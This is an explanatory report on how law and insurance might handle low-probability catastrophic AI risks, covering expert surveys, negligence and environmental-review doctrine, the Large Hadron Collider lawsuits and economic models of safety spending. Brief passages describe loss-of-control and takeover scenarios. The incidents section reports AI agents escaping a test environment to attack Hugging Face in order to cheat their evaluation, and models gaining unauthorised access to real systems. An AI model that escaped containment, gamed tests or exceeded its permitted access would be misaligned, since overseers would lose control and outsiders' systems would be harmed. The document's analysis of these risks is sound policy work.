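# Planning for Low-Probability Transformative AI Scenarios in Law and Insurance

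## What are low-probability transformative AI scenarios, and how unlikely are they?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. The companies closest to building it are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their work could go wrong in ways that would cause losses far beyond what a court could make anyone pay or an insurer could cover. A small chance of a very large loss is called a tail risk. Lawyers and insurers have long experience with tail risks such as earthquakes, reactor accidents and terrorism, but with AI, well-informed people disagree about the odds by a factor of hundreds and about the timing by decades.

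### The scenarios

The most extreme scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the goals engineers set in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect a neural network closely enough to notice the change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, AI agents build ever smarter versions of themselves and then kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and datacentres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Astral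 Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the agents could do so only after automating enough of the economy to survive without people. If the systems do stay obedient, the scenario still leaves power with a small group of technology owners and officials.

A person or group with bad intentions could use an AI system that follows their instructions to design or produce a pathogen that they could not have made alone. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a recent survey in which about seven in ten AI researchers were seriously concerned about dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% who were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

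Critical infrastructure (power, water, payments, hospitals) could fail through attack or error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by insurers and AI researchers, cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The report also notes that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could appear in thousands of places on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk, where one event produces claims on many policies at once.

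Any of these scenarios could cause an economic shock, or one could happen on its own. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers then withdrew cover. Their precedent is the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. A shock could also come from AI that works as intended but replaces workers, who would usually have nobody to sue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could replace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Mint.

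### Four sizes of loss

For law and insurance, the cause of a loss matters less than who could pay for it. Most AI losses so far are ordinary claims that the company or its insurer pays. Trout and colleagues see the most serious claims becoming more severe, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

Losses start to strain insurers at some hundreds of millions of dollars. Mint reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to writers who accused it of training its models on pirated books. The writers had sought damages that could have reached trillions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think insurers could sell AI policies with maximum payouts in the billions of dollars by 2030, provided the industry works together on data and standards.

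Some losses, such as those from an engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid, would be so large that only a state could pay them. There is no sharp threshold for such losses, because it depends on how much capital private insurers are willing to put at risk.

Finally, some losses would leave nobody to compensate. Human extinction is the clearest case, but permanent disempowerment also belongs here, because people living under the control of AI systems would have no court able to award them anything. The collapse of civilisation is different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a disaster could kill billions and still fall well short of extinction, since human populations are dispersed and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. It also argues that extinction could happen without a separate stage of collapse, in which case there might be no lesser disaster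 to learn from first. A societal-scale loss is any loss, including extinction, that no company or private insurer could pay for.

"Catastrophic" can refer to any of these sizes of loss. To an insurer, a catastrophe is typically a hurricane or an earthquake, which brings in many claims at once and which the private market largely survives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters to consider the death of more than 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, within five years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026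 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He meant something that no payment could put right. An insurer who offers to cover AI catastrophes and a policy writer who thinks them uninsurable may not disagree, because they may mean different events.

### Regulation, liability and insurance

Regulation lets a legislature or agency set conditions before any harm occurs, such as testing a model or restricting access to it, and punish a breach even if nobody was hurt. In June 2026, for instance, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Regulation is attractive for the largest losses because it does not depend on a victim surviving to bring a complaint. But officials have to know in advance what to require, and if they guess wrong, the public may lose a useful technology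 and be no safer.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when the injured person sues whoever caused it and a court orders compensation. The prospect of paying gives a developer a reason to be careful beforehand, and lets the developer, who knows the system best, choose the precautions. But a developer can lose no more than its assets, so a company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and liability does not fully deter such a company.

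Insurance pools losses in return for a premium. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. They can expect about ten losses a year, or $10 million in total, so each firm can insure itself for $10,000 a year plus the insurer's costs and profit. The number of losses will vary, but it will rarely exceed twenty. This relies on the losses being independent. If all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and one defect would hit them all, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. An insurer that has collected $10 million a year cannot cover that loss unless it has saved most of a century's premiums.

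### Estimates of the odds

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about these risks four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 respondents gave the worst outcomes a median probability of 5%. AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10%, the mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of the researchers gave a probability of at least 25%.

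The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so these are not estimates of extinction alone, and it set no deadline. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at frontier developers, who publish less and less, are probably underrepresented among them. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, since someone can think a disaster is 10% likely and still worry more about something else day to day.

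For a newer paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. The headline estimate of 10% matches the human median, but it should not count as independent evidence because the models learned from text in which people had already debated the number.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

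Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity depended on how fast the technology advances. If progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Weighting the two sets of estimates would require the odds of each scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute has not directly asked for. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best, but this is a forecast of a vote and can't be read as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

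Other panels sound more alarmed, partly because they answered broader questions. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. The 24 include inequality and environmental harm, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted as a catastrophe. For comparison, IDM cites an older tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which forecasters estimated about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The most recent poll is small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system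 would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

The highest estimates come from individuals, many of whom work or have worked for AI developers. The estimates below come from Mint, International Business Times Australia, Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

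| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction, no period given | at least 10% |
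| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction, no period given | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

According to Mint, Amodei's figure also covers severe misuse and the destabilising of society, which people could survive, so it is not the chance of extinction alone. Hubinger did mean extinction, but the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that he was giving his personal view and not Anthropic's, and he rates the risk from existing models as low. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that concedes that its sample is not representative. Hinton said of his own number, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

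That remark describes deep uncertainty, in which nobody can reliably assign probabilities and some possible outcomes may not have been identified. People dispute whether such estimates are good enough to base policy on, but the estimates do make "low-probability" a contested label. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, the same annual chance as a hundred-year flood, which planners do not ignore. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. By contrast, a 0.08% chance by 2030 is one in 1,250, which most people would call low.

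### How soon

The label "long-horizon" is no safer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, published on 10 November, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The forecast relies on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

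The Forecasting Research Institute's experts appear to expect slower AI progress. Even for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, they gave only a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. Combined with their 62% chance that it happens by 2050, this implies a chance of about 31% by 2035, though the figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. The milestones differ, since an automated researcher need not hurt anyone. Still, few people who expected AI to take over its own development in 2027 would put the chance of such an event by 2035 that low.

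There are reasons to distrust the early date. The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecast. According to the Irish Examiner, by January 2026 it had pushed superintelligence back to 2034. By April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their dates earlier again because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts extrapolate from tidy test problems. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between these results and the forecasts is widening. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between and puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

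The later forecasts are also uncertain. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind. The date matters to insurers because most commercial policies run for a year. They would have about fifteen renewals to correct the terms before 2042, but perhaps only one if the AI Futures Project is right.

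### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence now comes from actual incidents rather than forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it. The same month Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

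These events bear mostly on the smaller losses. They show that developers' containment can fail and that AI agents can intrude on outsiders' systems without being asked, which can lead to a cyber claim. They are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards for its tests and misconfigured environments contributed. On the largest losses, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can point to the narrow aim of the agents at Hugging Face, which were trying to beat a test, while someone who puts it at 50% will notice that hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered.

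## When does the law treat a remote danger as real enough to act on?

A court may consider a remote danger after an accident, when it decides whether someone should have guarded against the danger, or beforehand, when someone asks it to stop an activity. Courts have far more experience with cases brought after accidents, and they developed most of their thinking about small risks in those cases.

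### Small risks in negligence

A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would and somebody is hurt as a result. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew over a fence 17 feet above the pitch and injured Miss Stone outside her home, nearly 100 yards from the batsman. Batsmen had hit balls into the road about six times in 28 years, so the club could foresee that one might eventually hit somebody. The House of Lords still ruled for the club, because the chance was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it. LawTeacher's *Bolton v Stone* adds that a higher fence would have been impractical and that cricket was useful to the community.

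In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. A ship's engineers had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal from welding at a wharf fell onto something floating in it, and the fire damaged two ships. The trial judge rejected the negligence claim because he found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible "only in very exceptional circumstances". The Privy Council disagreed because the engineers had no valid reason to neglect the risk. They could have removed it by stopping the discharge, which was illegal and wasted money.

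So a defendant may dismiss a danger outright only if it is physically impossible or too far-fetched for a reasonable person to consider, and must weigh any other danger. English judges still do this weighing. In a 2020 case about another cricket ball, the High Court considered how serious an accident might be, how likely it was and what could prevent it (Goudie, 2020, *Liability for Accident in Public Park*). This weighing has a limit, however. Lord Reid, who sat in both of the older cases, thought that if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

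### The Hand formula

American judges sometimes express the same trade-off as a formula. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the owner owes a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

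B < P × L

Suppose that an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The developer would have a duty to take a precaution that removed the danger for $8 million a year, but not one that cost $12 million. A precaution that only halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by $5 million a year, so the developer would not have to take it if it cost $8 million.

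The formula's result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the developer can skip the precaution. Estimates for AI vary so widely that both sides of a lawsuit could use the formula and reach opposite results.

The expected-loss calculation becomes even less stable when the loss is human extinction, as Johnson shows in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). If extinction is an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, while a chance of exactly zero gives none. Yet a scientist might describe either chance as no significant risk.

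Putting a finite price on humanity does not help much, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Judge Richard Posner did this for a particle collider on Long Island that some people feared could create a destructive form of matter. He priced extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster in each of ten years. The expected loss was $500 million, which turned the project's other net benefits of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. He appears to have left out Posner's doubling of the figure for future generations, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. If a life is worth $5 million, a figure economists have inferred from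 the extra pay for dangerous jobs, the expected loss is $30 billion and the collider looks indefensible.

The formula is more useful when the precaution is cheap. Even at Posner's $600 trillion valuation of human extinction, an $8 million precaution is worthwhile if it removes more than a 1 in 75 million chance of extinction. At $5 million a life, the threshold is about 1 in 4 billion. Someone who thinks AI poses any appreciable risk of extinction should therefore accept the $8 million precaution at either valuation. The value placed on a life matters much more when the precaution is to abandon the project.

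### Environmental review of unlikely disasters

Negligence law gives developers a reason to think ahead, but it does not require them to publish their reasoning. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a US federal agency must study the effects of any major action that could significantly affect the environment and publish an environmental impact statement before going ahead. The agency does not have to choose the safest option.

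Since the 1970s, courts have allowed US agencies to leave "remote and speculative" effects out of environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. This makes sense for far-fetched accidents, but an agency that knows too little about a possible catastrophe could avoid studying it by calling it speculative. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the Act, adopted a rule to prevent this. An agency that could not obtain important information had to describe the worst that could happen and how likely it was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil near Galveston.

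In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to analyse the worst case when evidence about a danger was missing. Agencies complained that they could always imagine something worse, and the Council withdrew the rule in 1986. Its replacement still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". A gap in the evidence could therefore excuse an agency from analysing the worst case. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In 2025 the Council rescinded its regulations altogether, leaving agencies with their own procedures and the National Environmental Policy Act, which since 2023 has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

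After the September 11 attacks, opponents of nuclear plants wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to include terrorism in its environmental reviews. The NRC refused, partly because it could not calculate the odds of an attack. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this reason in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a case about storing spent fuel at a California plant. The court reasoned that an agency can study a danger without putting a number on it, and that the NRC was already strengthening security against the attacks it called too speculative to study.

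The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey v. NRC* (2009). It required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an agency's decision and the harm, and it thought that renewing a reactor's licence was too far removed from a possible terrorist attack on it. The court also accepted that the NRC had already studied sabotage and had concluded that it would have no worse results than a severe accident.

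Even under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a project's opponents win only a study and perhaps a delay. ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) summarises a later case about a California laboratory for dangerous pathogens. The Department of Energy won after it had examined a direct terrorist attack and the theft and release of a pathogen, and had found no significant impact from theft by an outsider.

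The Supreme Court has since made such challenges harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that the agency approving an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that might follow, because those were separate projects the agency did not regulate. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a study should reach. The ruling makes it easier for an agency to leave out what other people might do, but it did not settle the dispute over nuclear plants because the case was not about terrorism.

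### The Large Hadron Collider cases

The most extreme test of these rules involved the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built under the French-Swiss border to collide protons at almost the speed of light. Under some theories of gravity, the collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might survive, draw in the matter around it and eventually consume the Earth.

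Ellis, Giudice and colleagues reviewed the danger from tiny black holes for CERN and found no risk. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Even one that lasted should be harmless, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth, and some very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

Opponents sued anyway. Johnson recounts that a Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. The US case began in Hawaii. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes the plaintiffs as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They argued that the US government had helped fund the collider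 and should have prepared an environmental impact statement.

The government replied that the injury was not personal to Sancho, since the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world, according to Ashley Tan, an editor of a technology law review. It also argued that CERN was responsible for the machine and that the plaintiffs had sued about a decade too late. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the US role was too small for the Act to apply. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

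A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, opposed the appeal. In a brief filed by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), they pointed out that the United States supplied only 10% of the money and that withdrawing it would not stop the collider.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Wagner's lawsuit over CERN's collider for lack of standing. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a plaintiff in US federal court needs an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The judges held that Wagner had only a "speculative fear of future harm" and not a credible threat. They added that his case would have failed even if the threat had been credible, because a ruling against the US government would not have stopped the collider. The government was only an observer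 on CERN's council and could not control the machine, and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

The Ninth Circuit did not say what probability would have been enough, and its ruling is not a binding precedent. Other courts have occasionally found very small risks sufficient for standing. In a 2006 case about an ozone-depleting pesticide, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, because the environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members and could expect two to four of them to fall ill. That reasoning applies to many small, independent harms but not to a single event that kills everyone or no one. The Supreme Court was also sceptical of statistical arguments for standing in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it required a threatened injury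 to be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk".

### Residual risk in Germany

A German citizen living in Zurich, some 220 km from the collider, took Germany, a CERN member state, to court instead of CERN itself. She wanted the courts to make Germany press for lower collision energies, because she feared that the Earth might otherwise have less than five years left. She relied on the right to life in the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect people from dangers that others create.

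Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the limits of that duty in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a new type of nuclear reactor. It held that lawmakers cannot guarantee absolute safety but must guard against harm as far as practical reason requires. Everyone has to bear the residual risk as part of living in a technological society.

The same court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), applied this doctrine to the collider. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Current science must "practically exclude" harm on an apocalyptic scale. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or cannot entirely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions and, if it takes part in the dangerous activity, stop doing so.

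The woman lost, although this sounds like a test she could pass. SBS quotes the Bundesverfassungsgericht as saying she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, while the majority rejected the assumptions behind them. The court reasoned that if an undisproved model were enough to stop an experiment, research at the frontier of physics would be impossible. The judges also left the government to assess the scientific dispute. They would find a breach only if the state had done nothing or its measures fell far short of what was needed.

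### How a judge could assess the danger

No court held a trial on the evidence about black holes. Johnson, a law professor, thought one should. He did not want judges to stop every experiment too complicated for them to understand, but if they always declined to hear such cases, scientists alone would judge the risks they imposed on everyone else.

He first had to show that a US court could stop an activity merely because it was dangerous. Judges rarely do, because the injury may never happen and safety regulations usually deal with the danger. His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), in which a railway wanted to stop a company from mining coal under a mountainside above its track. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the appeals court said that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" and ruled for the railway. The precedent is weaker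 for the collider because the trial judge had found it probable that the ground would slip and doubted only whether it would hit a train, whereas the collider dispute was about whether the dangerous physical process could happen at all.

Johnson then considered a preliminary injunction, which would halt the collider until a trial. Under one common test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in their favour. Losing the Earth is plainly worse than delaying an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge cannot check the physics, and the usual rules for screening expert evidence don't help. Judges ask whether a theory is testable, but here the test is the experiment itself. They also ask whether other scientists accept it, but the plaintiffs were accusing those scientists of misjudging the risk. Johnson's version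 of the test also leaves out a further obstacle, the Supreme Court's requirement in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that irreparable harm be likely and not just possible.

His solution was for judges to examine the scientists' conduct instead of their equations. They would ask whether the theory behind a safety assurance is new or changing quickly and whether the calculations could contain mistakes. They would also look for groupthink and for people who stand to gain from a reassuring answer.

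Johnson's account reflects poorly on CERN. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but by 2001 theorists had shown that CERN's new collider might. Every author of the two main safety papers had ties to CERN. Four physicists who assessed the collider on Long Island regarded a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable". Johnson still thought the odds of disaster were very slim and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine.

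These questions can help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but a judge cannot work out the probability of harm from distrust. Researchers at most ambitious laboratories work closely together and want their project to go ahead, so a judge who relied on such signs alone could halt a great deal of harmless research. These signs are a better reason to order an independent safety review than a permanent stop.

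### Asking a court to stop an AI project

Someone who asked a US federal court to stop an AI project because it might end humanity would probably lose on standing, as Wagner did. A plaintiff with a smaller, more concrete harm would have a better chance. Hugging Face, for example, could point to the attack it suffered from OpenAI's agents and ask for controls to prevent another. Suing the developer directly would also avoid one of Wagner's problems, because a court could order the developer to change what it does. A plaintiff could also try a state court, which is not bound by the federal rules on standing, though many states have similar rules.

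An AI plaintiff has more scientific support than the collider's opponents had. Most physicists rejected the black-hole scenario outright, whereas many AI researchers, including some at frontier developers, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. A developer could hardly call the danger too far-fetched for a reasonable person to consider. But these estimates are for AI as a whole, so the plaintiff would still have to explain how one company's system could cause the harm, and why stopping it would help if its competitors carried on.

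The order the plaintiff asks for also matters. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments resemble the oil spill in Sydney Harbour, because fixing them costs little compared with the harm they could allow. An order to isolate test systems properly would be much easier to justify than an order to abandon a model. The second order is closer to the blasting ban sought in an 1892 case that Johnson describes. A New York court refused that ban because it would have ended all public improvements, but invited the plaintiff to come back with stronger evidence.

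Environmental review offers less, because the National Environmental Policy Act applies only to federal actions and a private company's training run is not one. A datacentre that needs a federal permit could require a study, but after *Seven County* the agency could probably limit the study to matters such as water and electricity and leave out what the AI might do.

A German plaintiff could now give a more coherent account of the danger than the woman in Zurich did. The size of the harm would also count in the plaintiff's favour under the German threshold, which resembles the precautionary principle. But the duty falls on the German state, which has no direct control over a developer in California and has wide discretion over which precautions to take.

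The US rules can treat the same risk differently before and after an accident. Under the Hand formula, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss can make a developer negligent for skipping an $8 million precaution. Before the accident, a federal judge could call that chance too speculative to sue over. Making people wait is tolerable for ordinary accidents, because the victims can sue later, but a lawsuit may be worthless after a societal-scale loss. The judges in *Harris Stanley Coal* would not wait for an accident, but Gillmor left the dispute over the collider to the political process, and the German judges left it to the government.

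## Why prepare for such scenarios before any such harm has occurred?

A legislature can require tests, incident reports or insurance on whatever evidence it finds good enough, without waiting for an injured plaintiff or proof that harm is imminent. Economists and lawyers have given several reasons to do so before a disaster. Arguments from expected loss depend on a numerical probability, so disagreement about the odds carries over to them. Arguments about irreversible harm can start from a rough probability, and arguments about how legislatures behave hardly depend on one.

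### What a small chance of death is worth

Governments already pay to reduce small risks of death on roads and in factories. If they should pay the same amount for the same reduction in risk whatever the cause, and spending can reduce the risk of death from AI, then they should pay to reduce that risk too.

US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. Like the $5 million used for the collider, this figure comes mainly from the pay for dangerous jobs, so it applies to small risks of death. If 100 people each face a 1% chance of death, on average one of them will die, so removing the risk is worth $10 million, or $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) points out that $100,000 is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people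 could spread the payment over that time, at 5–10% of their income each year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 would pay for eliminating the risk entirely, which no one can do. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only some of the risk. His baseline is a one-time 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. An average American's remaining life, valued as of ten years from now and discounted to the present, is worth about 120 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption, and avoiding the removable half is worth 0.6. On these assumptions, the best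 policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. He approximates that the first dollar spent in the baseline yields about $3 of benefit. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar yields only 30 cents and the best policy is to spend nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for 2030 of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. These fall on either side of the point where Jones's model switches from heavy spending to none, though his model concerns extinction.

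Inputs other than the probability are also weak. Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, so he chose a wide range of values. The $10 million figure comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year. It cannot hold for much larger risks, since a person facing ten separate 1% risks could not pay the $1 million it implies to escape them. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right amount was. His result supports the claim that current spending is too low more strongly than it supports the 15.8% figure. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

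Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even without any special concern for people not yet born. They think a democratic government could not act on longtermism, the view that the welfare of the far future should guide what people do now, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

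In *Catastrophe* (2004), which also discusses AI, the judge Richard Posner put a price on the collider's risk. He also suggested dividing what a government spends to remove a danger by the danger's probability. This uses the same arithmetic without first putting a price on humanity. A government that will pay at most $10 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction implicitly values humanity at $10 trillion, less than half of annual US output. Few voters would endorse that valuation if they saw it. But like the Hand formula, the method is reliable only if the probability is accurate.

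### How much risk to accept for faster growth

A society could also decline to build the technology. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a choice between ordinary growth of 2% a year and AI that raises growth to 10% but might immediately kill everyone. The highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

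| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For unlimited consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

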